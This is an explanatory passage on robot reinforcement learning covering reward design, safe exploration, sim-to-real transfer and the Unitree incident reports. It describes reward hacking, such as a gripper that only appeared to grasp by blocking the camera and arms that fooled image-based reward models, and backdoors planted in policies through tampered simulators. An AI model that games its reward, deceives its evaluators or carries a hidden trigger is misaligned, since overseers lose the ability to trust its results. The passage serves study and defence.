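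One practical argument for lenient penalties is that an untrained agent crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to a realistic value as the driving improves.

### Gaps in the formula

A reward can also have its optimum in the wrong place even when no term is obviously missing. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid using a speed term with the same form as the robot dog's. When told to stand still, the robot crept forward every time. At a drift of 0.2 metres per second, the term still equals exp(−0.04/0.25), or 85 percent of its maximum.

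This happens because the curve is flat at its peak. For a small drift v, the loss is about v²/0.25, which shrinks much faster than v as v approaches zero. Any benefit roughly proportional to v, such as easier balance while stepping, therefore outweighs the loss when v is small enough. Bora added a penalty proportional to |v| whenever the command was zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

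In another run, Bora left out the penalty on twisting the waist, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The waist stayed at its 45-degree limit throughout the test. The robot earned a higher total reward than with the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often, so the problem was not visible in the training statistics. Bora used one simulated robot and one training seed, so these runs demonstrate a mechanism but do not show how common it is.

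### From the 2017 gripper to a real arm

The best-known case in robotics is from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind's safety team. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward to these choices and trained a policy on it. In one task, a simulated gripper that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, this worked because the evaluators saw the scene from a single angle. OpenAI added thick lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

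Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case that was more dangerous to hardware. They wanted a humanoid to fall with less damage, and in preliminary simulated trials they rewarded it for bracing with its arms, as people do. It learned to push its arms out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints on a real robot. The final reward leaves out bracing and instead penalises contact forces, motor torques and joints hitting their limits. The policy trained with this reward bends the arms into a triangle that spreads the impact, and the team then ran it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

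Their first reward specified how to fall safely, and the later one specified the damage to avoid. Knox and colleagues recommend the second approach in general, but the designer must still decide how heavily to weight each kind of damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the G1's head and hands a weight of 1,000, its shoulders 1, and its torso and thighs 0.5, based on replacement cost and importance. In tests on the real robot, the resulting policy cut the peak impulse of a fall by 22 percent compared with letting the joints go limp.

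On physical arms, the clearest recent cases involve rewards from a neural network that scores how well camera images match an instruction, so engineers don't have to write a formula for every task. *Robometer* (2026) describes training a real Franka arm with two of these models. In one task, the arm had to put a bowl on the table. One of the models, RoboReward, reported success 51 times, and 45 of these reports were false, often because the arm had moved some other object.

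The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave these attempts the top score. After training, the arm still often dropped the corn into various parts of the rack, and its success rate had not risen from the initial 20 percent. The reward had reinforced an existing mistake.

The newer model, also called Robometer, made no false declarations in the bowl task, and the arm's success rate rose from 20 to 85 percent. It failed on a drawer task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it in simulation to train policies to open the middle of several drawers, then ran them on a real Franka arm. Success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent of trials, but the share in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of which drawer had opened reached 20 percent success, with 10 percent wrong drawers.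 With 120 trials per condition, the difference in wrong-drawer rates is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula. Their training method limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. In theory, the best policy under such a limit multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the run's score and a larger β means a tighter limit. When the limit is tight, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Before training, runs that opened the correct drawer scored 0.64 on average, runs that opened a wrong drawer scored 0.61, and the average for all runs was 0.32. Most runs achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with runs that opened a drawer, whether correct or wrong.

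### Telling reward hacking from other failures

A policy is hacking its reward when it scores highly on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. Odd behaviour alone does not show this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real measures of the task separately, and to suspect hacking when the reward rises and those measures do not. This check would have missed the drawer case, where success also rose. Knox and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which engineers score a run that contains the bad behaviour, then score the same run with only that behaviour removed. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

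With a simulator error, by contrast, the behaviour earns a high reward in simulation and a low one on the robot, because the physics differ. The error can also corrupt the reward itself. In Meng and colleagues' simulator, neighbouring parts of the humanoid overlapped slightly, and the software computed enormous contact forces that no real robot would experience. The team excluded those contacts because the reward would otherwise have penalised the policy for damage that never happened. Some policies exploit faulty physics to earn reward.

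If the reward stays low everywhere, the policy has failed to learn, and the cause may be a bug or an impossible task. *PhySA* (2026) describes a bonus for staying upright that its developers carried over from another simulated humanoid. The bonus required a height of 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands at 0.79, so the robot received a 10-point penalty at every step even when it stood perfectly. Bora asked a humanoid to copy a leg lift in which its centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot holding the pose would topple. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration failed, and correcting the pose solved the problem.

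### What the remedies leave unsolved

Designers usually respond by watching the trained policy and revising the reward, as Shi and colleagues did. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. This method corrects only behaviour that someone notices. In the delivery example, the fast policy has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 test trips without a collision, so the designer could miss the problem. The revised reward may also suit only the algorithm, training time and test conditions that the designer used, and Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of this.

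Human preferences help when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it. OpenAI's system learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A hand-written reward took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip. But a learned reward does not penalise flaws that the evaluators fail to notice, as the gripper example showed.

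Demonstrations are also limited because a robot's body differs from a person's. A metal robot lacks the soft, healing arms that people can use to brace themselves. Meng and colleagues' policy sometimes rotated the robot's waist by 180 degrees during a fall, which no human could have demonstrated. The humanoid in *Learning to Walk in Costume* learned from reference motions but still needed the extra reward terms for its feet.

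For rewards based on images, Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. Engineers run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and see whether a known kind of failure scores above the runs it would replace. The check took 120 to 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040, and it was correct in all nine of their studies. They also found that they could repair the reward by putting every object the instruction did not name back in its original place after each simulated run, then rendering the images again and scoring those. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 percent. However, the check requires someone to think of the failure beforehand, and the repair requires a simulator in which objects can be moved back.

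A hard limit on collisions removes the need to choose a penalty for them. If the delivery robot may collide on at most 0.2 percent of trips, it can't use the fast policy on every trip, however many points that would earn. The optimal policy still uses the whole allowance. A robot that can mix the two policies would use the fast one on about 2 percent of trips, which would double its collisions from one a day to two.

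To train a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up, Ishihara and colleagues at Sony replaced the entire reward with limits. The training algorithm adjusts the weight on each limit automatically. Five hand-written rewards had failed at this task in simulation, though the team does not claim that every reward would fail. On the real robot, the policy succeeded from all 19 starting poses.

Their tests also show that using a limit to fix one problem can make another worse. With limits on the final pose and on falling, leg speed peaked at about 3 radians per second in simulation. When the team added a limit on the body touching the floor, contact became rarer but the peak speed rose to 8.9. A further limit on leg speed brought the peak down to 1.1, but contact then became more frequent than before. With all five limits in place, the body still touched the floor 0.6 percent of the time, although the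 stated limit was zero. Some goals, such as walking as fast as possible, can't be written as limits and still need a reward. The limits also take time to have any effect, because the algorithm starts with every weight at zero and raises the weights only as the policy breaks the limits, though these early violations do no damage in a simulator.

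## Learning by trial and error on physical machines

A learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Most training takes place in simulators, where mistakes do no damage. But simulators model some things poorly, such as the friction and bending as a plug goes into a socket, so some researchers train on the robot itself. A policy is at its worst when training starts, and its mistakes then can damage the robot and anything near it.

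### Why exploration causes damage

A policy-gradient update changes the probability of actions that the robot has tried. A penalty for breaking a part, however large, therefore has no effect on the policy until the robot breaks one. A single breakage may not be enough for the robot to learn to avoid the next, because the algorithm has to identify which of the preceding actions caused it.

Gentle exploration isn't enough to prevent damage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an arm pushes a plug into a socket and chooses a new force 20 times a second. The policy's average command is 10 newtons, exploration adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 newtons, and the pins bend at 25 newtons. A single command exceeds that limit with a probability of 0.13 percent. But a five-second trial contains 100 commands, so about 13 percent of trials bend the pins, or about 63 trials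 in a run of 500.

Halving the noise almost eliminates the damage, but the robot has to try forces close to the damaging ones to learn to insert the plug. If insertion takes a push of 20 newtons, the robot now reaches that force in about 0.3 percent of trials, compared with 90 percent before, and would find the solution by chance only once or twice in the whole run.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes a sensible average command. An untrained network's average command is arbitrary, so the robot may push hard in the wrong direction. Any damage then changes the task. Once a pin has bent, later trials train the policy on a damaged socket that no other robot will encounter.

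### How a training run is organised

In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) trained robot arms to insert plugs, keys and socket wrenches. A rigid fixture held the target, and the arm started every trial from the same pose with the part already in its gripper. A trial ended after five seconds, or earlier if the hand strayed more than 5 centimetres from the working area. The arm's built-in controller compensated for gravity and joint friction throughout, because an arm that also had to learn this would collapse. The researchers inspected the parts before and after each run of 500 trials and replaced those whose wear had changed the task. If they found damage, they discarded the data collected since the last inspection and repeated the run.

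Resets were easy here because the part stayed in the gripper. When a robot can drop or knock away an object, someone has to put it back unless the robot can. One solution is to train the robot on two tasks that undo each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) cites a robot hand that trained this way for over 60 hours without a human reset. In the paper's own tests, an arm alternately put a cube in a tray and took it out. The arm's policies came from human demonstrations and did not change during the tests, so the results concern the demands of practice rather than reinforcement learning. In a ten-minute pilot session, failed attempts took up 56 percent of the time the policies were running. At the end, the arm twice failed to pick up the cube from the same position, and the scheduling program would have kept repeating the attempt, which took 48 seconds each time.

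In a later 51-minute comparison, calling a person after two failures in a row doubled the calls for help per success and saved no robot time. An attempt straight after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other, so there was little reason to stop. The result comes from only five sessions on one arm and may not hold elsewhere, and a policy that is still learning could get stuck more often.

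A person can also take over when the robot is about to do harm. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this requires constant vigilance, and that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long training can last. Frequent intervention can also slow learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes, then hold back even if the robot goes the wrong way. The operator demonstrates the task again only after five failures in a row. Because the operator deliberately lets the robot make mistakes, preset safety boundaries have to prevent accidents.

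Human resets, fallback behaviour and blocked actions make it hard to judge how safely a policy learned. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record them alongside the learning itself. Without that record, evaluators may not be able to tell whether a run had no accidents because the policy was cautious or because a supervisor was attentive.

Engineers can limit force by capping the command or by using impedance control, which makes the hand behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its target position. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a hand blocked 5 millimetres short of its target pushes with 10 newtons, so a small position error produces a moderate force. A policy that commands force directly lacks this protection, and if the plug is not yet touching anything, the force accelerates the arm towards an impact.

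### Twenty-two insertion tasks

Voigt and Haddadin compared these arrangements in an unusually large experiment. Over two years, including preparation, they ran 22 tasks on 22 Franka arms, one task per arm, with no simulation. The parts included USB, HDMI and mains plugs, a padlock key and hexagonal wrenches, with clearances from 1 millimetre down to less than 0.1 millimetres. The main results cover 462,000 trials with two algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. They ran each combination of task, algorithm and settings three times, with 500 trials per run.

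The researchers wanted to know how much physical knowledge engineers have to build in before learning becomes reliable. They numbered the levels of knowledge from I to VI but did not test level I, which relies on camera images, because a camera cannot measure the forces inside a socket. At levels II to V a neural network chose the actions. The table gives the average success rate over the 22 tasks, using the better of the two algorithms for each task.

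| Level | What the engineers built in | Policy commands force | Policy commands velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Readings and commands for each joint | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| III | Readings and commands for the hand's motion in space | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| IV | As III, with action sizes that experts scaled for each task | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| V | As IV, with exploration that shrinks after each success | not run in full | 46.2% |

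With a single algorithm for every task, level V averaged 37.4 percent for PPO and 40.2 percent for SAC. Results varied widely between tasks. The level V policies inserted one socket wrench every time but the USB-C plug in only 1 percent of trials.

Level VI replaces the neural network with a Tactile Skill, in which engineers divide the insertion into approach, contact and push, all under impedance control. The robot then learns 33 numbers by trial and error, including its speed, the stiffness of the virtual spring, the pushing force and the size of a small wiggle. This method solved all 22 tasks, each in under an hour of learning.

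Damage was worst at level IV with force commands, even though level IV was far more successful than level II. SAC damaged 26 objects and PPO 31, each in 33,000 reported trials, or roughly one object per thousand trials. Scaling up the actions gave the policy enough force to insert a plug, and therefore enough to break one when it missed. At level V with force commands, the damage exceeded the experiment's safety threshold, and the researchers did not run the full set of tasks.

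The Tactile Skill caused no damage beyond normal wear in a similar number of trials, about 35,000, even though only 3 percent of its trials during learning succeeded on one of the hardest tasks. The spring-like control kept the forces moderate whichever settings the robot tried, so a failed attempt usually wasted only a few seconds.

The study is strong evidence that structure of this kind makes exploration less destructive, but the gap between 46 and 100 percent is hard to interpret because the two figures were measured differently. The study counted a task as solved by the Tactile Skill once the robot had made three successful insertions in a row with the same settings, which never happened in 4 of the 211 completed runs. The neural networks' scores are averages over the last 100 trials of training. At levels II to IV, the exploration noise was still at full size in those trials, so the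 same policies might have done better with it switched off.

The reward may also have contributed to the damage. It gave the neural networks points for moving closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it, but did not penalize pressing hard. A penalty on contact force might have reduced the breakages, though probably not the early ones. The Tactile Skill had no force penalty either, but its controller limited the forces.

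The winning method is the researchers' own, and they declare a potential conflict of interest because Haddadin invented the Franka robot. They did not compare the Tactile Skill with other structured methods or with policies that start from demonstrations. Every task had a rigid fixture and a goal position that someone had shown the arm beforehand. A robot that had to find the socket would make larger errors, and the study does not show how often it would break things. The researchers also ran each setting only three times, although the differences between levels IV and II are large.

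Tests with industrial partners are better evidence of reliability than the 100 percent figure. In one, the arm assembled control-cabinet modules, whose pins bend permanently under a sideways force of a few newtons. After about an hour of learning, it completed 50 full assemblies in a row. Engineers had programmed the movements between contacts by hand, which left the robot little to explore.

### Recovery controllers

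A walking robot can't rely on a fixture, and its most damaging failure is usually a fall. One precaution is a recovery controller, a separate program that takes over when the robot leaves a region its designers consider safe, steadies it, and then hands control back. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) used only simulations to study how a recovery controller affects learning.

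The safe region is a range of heights and tilts of the robot's body. It starts very small and grows during training. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, even the largest region allows a tilt of only around 10 degrees, whereas a tilt of more than 60 degrees counts as a fall. The recovery controller therefore takes over often, usually well before a fall.

Overriding the policy with a recovery controller can corrupt the learning signal. Suppose the robot leans forward and the policy proposes leaning further, but the recovery controller makes it step back and it stays up. An earlier method stores the policy's proposal alongside the good outcome. If PPO learns from that record, it makes leaning further more probable, although the robot never did it. The usual statistical correction weights each action by its probability density under the policy divided by its density under the controller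 that chose it. This fails when the recovery controller is deterministic, because its choice has no density to divide by.

Daneshmand and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the recovery controller's actions out of the update:

∇J = E[ ( Σₜ 1[sₜ is safe] · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) · G ]

Here G is the return of the whole run, and 1[…] equals 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. The formula works because the probability of a run is a product of factors, one for each action and one for each response of the environment. Only the factors for the policy's own actions depend on the network's weights, so the others disappear from the gradient of the log-probability. Rewards during a recovery still count towards G, so the policy learns from the consequences of actions that lead to a recovery.

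J in this formula is the return of the policy and the recovery controller together, so the policy may come to depend on the controller. To counter this, SafeExplorer also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only in successful recoveries. On the Go1, the recovery controller was still active in about 5 percent of steps at the end of training, and the policy scored lower without it.

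The team compared SafeExplorer with plain PPO on the Go1 and two standard simulated bodies, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The table shows average falls over ten training runs. Training the recovery controllers also caused falls, so the last column adds these to SafeExplorer's before comparing the total with PPO's.

| Robot | Falls, plain PPO | Falls, SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery controller | Overall reduction |
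|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

Without that adjustment, the reductions are about 255-, 43- and 21-fold. Which comparison is fairer depends on where the recovery controller comes from, since engineers may already have one, or may train one in a simulator or a padded rig and reuse it for many policies. Even so, the failure counts are far too high for most hardware. The Go1 runs correspond to about 44 hours of real time, so 830 falls is about one every three minutes, compared with about one every nine seconds for plain PPO.

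The results also depend heavily on the quality of the recovery controller. On the Ant, 8.7 percent of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. Two methods that the team adapted from earlier work used the same controller without SafeExplorer's corrections and averaged about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than PPO with no recovery controller. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, SafeExplorer with weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO, and the robot failed to learn its task.

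A likely reason is that the controller takes over at a slight lean from which the policy might have recovered, and the robot then falls. The policy also gets less practice at staying upright. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller before training begins, by starting it in states from which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often it prevents the fall. On Walker2D, this test predicted the outcome, but the controller's reward during its own training did not.

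### Building a robot that can take it

The other approach is to accept the bad actions and build a machine that withstands them. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical robot modelled on the simulated Ant. The robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, and its parts cost about $2,200. Its motors are large for its size, and the joint limits prevent the legs from hitting each other or the body. If it rolls over, it can keep walking on its back, as long as its knees have their full range of motion. The body and legs are 3D-printed, so a researcher can replace a broken part cheaply.

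The team also designed the task to avoid resets. The robot earns reward for moving in a set direction within a circle with a 30-centimetre radius. When it crosses the edge, the rewarded direction flips to point back towards the centre, so nobody has to carry it to a starting position. For SAC, they cut the initial period of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes) to reduce the risk of damage. This made little difference to final performance.

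In five 80-minute runs with each of two algorithms, the robot learned to walk every time, usually within about an hour. People still had to untangle its cables, more often with SAC, whose policies moved the robot more. A leg broke in one run, and the team repaired it within ten minutes and carried on. On earlier versions of the robot, leg housings cracked, a hip cover fractured and holes wore in the feet. The feet now have rubbery printed socks. Dust from the wooden floor changed the friction during training.

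A $500 version of the robot also learned to walk, but its motors are weaker. They are rated at 0.28 newton-metres, while a knee needs about 0.54 when two legs carry the weight. In a stress test with stalled joints, one knee motor overheated and shut down after half an hour. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler and more durable robot that operates the joystick of a game controller. All its moving parts run on bearings to reduce wear, and it has trained for weeks without a mechanical failure.

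This approach becomes harder as robots get bigger. When a 1.2-kilogram robot drops by 10 centimetres, its body has to absorb about 1 joule. A 35-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres has to absorb about 200 joules. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that more complex robots could need substantially more engineering. A sturdy body also protects only the robot. The 26 to 31 objects in the insertion study were connectors, keys and similar parts, and a tougher arm would not have protected them from damage.

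## Moving a policy from simulation to a physical robot

Training a policy in a simulator avoids the bent pins and repeated falls of learning on hardware, but the policy must then work on a physical robot it has never controlled. Engineers usually build a simulator, fit it to the robot, randomise the simulator's parameters, train the policy, freeze it and deploy it. If the robot performs badly, they correct the simulator and train again.

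The sim-to-real gap consists of the differences between the simulator and the physical world that make a policy perform worse on the robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that the simulator need not be exact, because a policy can succeed if it tolerates the differences. But a small error in the simulator matters a great deal if the policy has come to depend on it.

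### What a simulator leaves out

At each short time step, a physics simulator computes the forces on every part of the robot and uses them to move the parts. Contact is especially hard to compute. A real rubber foot deforms under load, sticks to the floor and then slips, and its friction changes with its sliding speed. To run quickly, most simulators treat the parts as rigid and model each contact as a point or a small spring with a damper. A policy trained with these simplified contacts may grip a real object too loosely and drop it.

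Motors are another source of error. A simulated motor often delivers the requested torque immediately, while a real one lags, has play in its gears and may not respond to very small commands. Its firmware may also filter commands in ways the manufacturer does not disclose. Battery voltage drops when several joints accelerate at once, so the robot can run short of torque during a jump that the simulated robot completes.

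Sensors, networks and computers all add delay. If a robot is moving at 2 metres per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds means it acts on a position 10 centimetres behind its true one. Real sensor errors also differ from those in most simulators, which tend to add an independent random error to each reading. A real depth camera can lose whole patches at the edges of objects, and its errors can persist from one frame to the next. Averaging ten readings cuts independent noise by about two thirds but does not reduce an error that all ten share.

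Wear and heat change the robot after engineers have fitted the simulator, so the gap between the two can grow during use. The simulator's test of success may also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated insertion that counts as successful because the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

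Some of these quantities are easy to measure. For the Open Ant, the small four-legged robot described above, Lupu and colleagues put one leg on a kitchen scale and pushed it down in steps of 0.1 radians. The readings gave the joint's stiffness, about 19 newton-metres per radian. To measure friction, they placed the robot on a tilted plate of the floor material. An object starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt angle equals the friction coefficient, so their value of 0.6 corresponds to a tilt of about 31 degrees. They also found that the motors in the $500 version respond one time step late, a delay their simulator did not yet include.

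When a quantity is hard to measure, engineers can learn a correction to the simulator from data. Tang and colleagues describe four-legged robots whose simulators contained a neural network trained to imitate the real motors. For fast drones, other researchers trained a network to predict the aerodynamic forces that the physics model missed.

To check the fit, engineers can record a run on the robot, send the same commands to the simulator and compare the two motions. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as the average squared distance between them:

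E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ(simulated) − sₜ(real) ‖²

A large error in the replay suggests a problem with the masses, friction or motors. If the motions match but the policy still acts in the wrong place or at the wrong time, *Physical AI* recommends comparing the sensor data and measuring the delay. The replay covers only movements in the recording, and the policy may learn very different ones during training.

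### Why training finds the simulator's errors

In early tests with the Open Ant, the simulated robot earned a high reward by jittering its feet rapidly. This moved it forward in the simulator, but the physical robot could not reproduce the behaviour. The team wanted the robot to move across the floor, and the reward measured that correctly. The problem was in the simulated physics, so changing the reward was not the obvious fix.

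The team changed the softness and damping of the simulated contacts, then sent rapid commands to the legs and checked that the robot no longer slid along the floor. They also made the simulated motors respond more gradually. They give no figures for the early policies, so the case shows how the problem arises but not how much it reduced performance.

Training tends to find such errors because it selects policies that score well in the simulator. Suppose the real walking speeds of 1,000 policies have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per second, and the simulator adds an independent error to each speed, with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, the fastest policy in simulation will appear about 4.6 centimetres per second faster than average. Its expected advantage on the robot is only about 2.3 centimetres per second, because half of its apparent lead came from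 simulator error.

Reinforcement learning can amplify simulator errors that make a robot look better than it is, because it refines behaviours as well as choosing among them. If such an error makes jittering earn slightly more reward than stepping, each update makes jittering more probable, and the policy then refines it. Training is less likely to expose errors that make the robot look worse, because it moves the policy away from the behaviours that reveal them.

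Lupu and colleagues later trained 2,304 policies in the corrected simulator, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. They tested a sample of them, with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, on the robot for ten minutes each. All of the sampled policies made the robot walk in the right direction, although the team had not randomised the simulator. But the simulator was unreliable for choosing the best policy, since the one that ranked first in simulation came sixth on the robot.

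Engineers can measure this reliability by testing several policies both in simulation and on the robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is close to zero, a better score in simulation is little evidence of better performance on the robot. Penalizing large or abruptly changing commands also helps, because it reduces the reward for tricks such as jittering.

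### What domain randomisation does to a controller

Domain randomisation trains a policy to work across a range of physical parameters. The TCV team used it in its plasma simulator. Boston Dynamics used a version of it to teach its humanoid Atlas to lift a fridge, having it practise on a very large number of simulated variations.

The scalar system from the section on optimal control, x′ = 1.2x + bu with u = −Kx, shows how this affects a controller. It is stable if 1.2 − bK lies between −1 and 1, so bK must lie between 0.2 and 2.2.

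Suppose the engineer does not know the actuator's strength b and randomises it between 0.5 and 2. With the weakest actuator, the gain K must be above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, or the error keeps growing. With the strongest, K must be below 2.2/2 = 1.1, or each correction overshoots by more than the original error. Only gains between 0.4 and 1.1 work for every b in the range. The original design's gain of 0.79 is acceptable, but the most aggressive design's gain of 1.19 is too high.

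*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) defines such a set for systems with any number of variables, and its method assumes the set is not empty. In the scalar case, the set is empty when the strongest actuator is at least 11 times as strong as the weakest.

| Actuator strengths to cover | Gains that are stable for all of them |
|---|---|
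| b = 1 only | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| b from 0.5 to 2 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| b from 0.5 to 2, with a delay of one step | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| b from 0.2 to 2.4 | none |

Training selects a gain from this set by minimising the average cost. A gain of 1.19 has an infinite average cost, as in the earlier example with two actuator strengths. More generally, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise any part of the range that has non-zero probability.

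If control effort is penalised as lightly as in the aggressive design and every b from 0.5 to 2 is equally likely, the best gain is about 0.89. With this more robust gain, each step on a machine with b = 1 leaves 31 percent of the error, compared with about 1 percent for the specialised controller, and the total cost is about 10 percent higher. On a machine with b = 0.5, the total cost is about 2.2 times that of a controller designed for that machine.

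A gain with a good average cost can also perform poorly on machines at the ends of the range. An engineer who cares most about the worst machine would choose a gain of 0.96, which reduces the highest cost by about 11 percent and raises the average by about 2 percent. Robust control takes this worst-case approach. Fujinami and colleagues found that it can work better when engineers have little data about the system. It can also be more cautious than necessary, and it is harder to compute for complex robots.

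Neither choice guarantees stability outside the range. The gain of 0.89 remains stable up to b = 2.47, but the training did not ensure this. At b = 3, an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 47 centimetres in ten steps.

A parameter that the engineer did not randomise can be just as damaging. If the command takes effect one step late, as on the cheaper Open Ant, the system becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − bKxₜ₋₁

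and is stable only if bK lies between 0.2 and 1. The controller with a gain of 0.89 now fails once b exceeds about 1.12, well inside the range it was trained on. Including the delay in training would fix this, but it would leave only gains between 0.4 and 0.5, which correct errors slowly.

To choose the range, Fujinami and colleagues recommend estimating the parameters from experiments on the real system, then randomising over the values that the data cannot rule out. More data narrows the range, so the policy loses less performance to randomisation. For linear systems, they prove that this loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of experiments, the best possible rate. Nobody has proved this for walking robots or robot hands, whose simulators may be wrong in ways that no parameter setting can correct.

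A policy can also adapt to the robot it is running on. In rapid motor adaptation, a neural network estimates features of the robot's dynamics from its recent movements, and the policy adjusts its actions to match. In the scalar system, this would be like estimating b and choosing K to suit it, instead of using one gain for every actuator. Neither the estimator's weights nor the policy's need to change during use. The estimate may still be wrong if the robot meets conditions unlike any in its training.

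### The Unitree videos

Even a perfect simulator does not prepare a policy for situations that nobody simulated. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot meets in use and those its policy was trained on, and the sim-to-real gap is one cause of it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes how the resulting errors compound. A slightly wrong action takes the robot into a less familiar state, where its next action is likely to be worse.

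A video from July 2025 may show an extreme case. In it, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree hangs from a crane and thrashes until the crane falls over, close to several people. Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK posted the video and wrote that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, identifies the robot as Unitree's H1 and notes that nobody had independently verified the clip. Futurism thought the robot looked like the smaller G1 and that the video might be a publicity stunt.

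If Liv's explanation is right, this was distribution shift. A policy trained only on the ground can rely on a push from the leg to move the body. In the air, the same push swings the leg and hardly corrects the body's tilt, so the policy may keep issuing large corrections. Dynamic Business also inferred a feedback loop in the robot's balance system, which Liv's statement does not mention. These reports do not say how the policy was trained. Wevolver's *Unitree H1 The World's First Full-size Motor Drive Humanoid Robot Flips* (2025) attributes an H1's backflip to deep reinforcement learning, which shows that the H1 can run such policies but not that REK used one.

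Even less is known about a video that spread in May 2025 and appears to show an H1 hanging from a stand and swinging its limbs at two people. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, nobody was injured. TechSpot reported that the video was undated and the cause of the robot's movements unclear. A YouTube channel suggested that the tether attached to the robot's head had made it react as if it were falling. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated this as a possibility while waiting for a reply from Unitree, but heise online described a coding error as more likely.

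*Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, attributes the event with much more certainty to a fault in the robot's "auto-correction system". The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could treat a guess about the cause as an established finding.

In February 2025, an H1 lurched towards spectators at a festival in Taishan, China, before security guards restrained it. Some viewers took this for an attack. According to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025), it is far more likely that the robot tripped over part of a barrier and flailed to regain its balance. Of these three events, only the one in July has an explanation from someone who was operating the robot.

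### Tampered simulators

Many engineers train policies in simulators that other people wrote or host. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that a tampered simulator can plant hidden behaviour in a policy. The policy works normally until the robot's sensors pick up a cue the attacker chose, then takes a harmful action. The attacker does not need access to the reward, so an engineer who checks only the reward code would find nothing wrong.

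The hidden behaviour carried over to two physical robots in the laboratory. When the cue was present, a small wheeled robot drove into another robot at a crossing, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped it. Without the cue, both did their tasks. Ordinary performance tests could miss the problem because they would probably never include the cue.

Rathbun and colleagues conclude that no existing defence applies directly. Some methods detect deviations from clean training data, but an engineer whose only simulator has been compromised has no clean data. Tampering can also resemble domain randomisation, which deliberately varies the simulation. For now, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code engineers can inspect, but they warn that inspection may miss tampering.

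Other defences start from the finished policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for sequences of an opponent's moves that make a policy perform unusually badly. This could expose a cue made up of such moves, but might miss one such as an object in the camera's view. *When the World Lies* (2026) extends the concern to learned world models, neural networks that predict how the environment will respond and can replace a conventional simulator. Inspecting their code would reveal little, because the behaviour is in the network's weights.

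### Detecting unfamiliar situations

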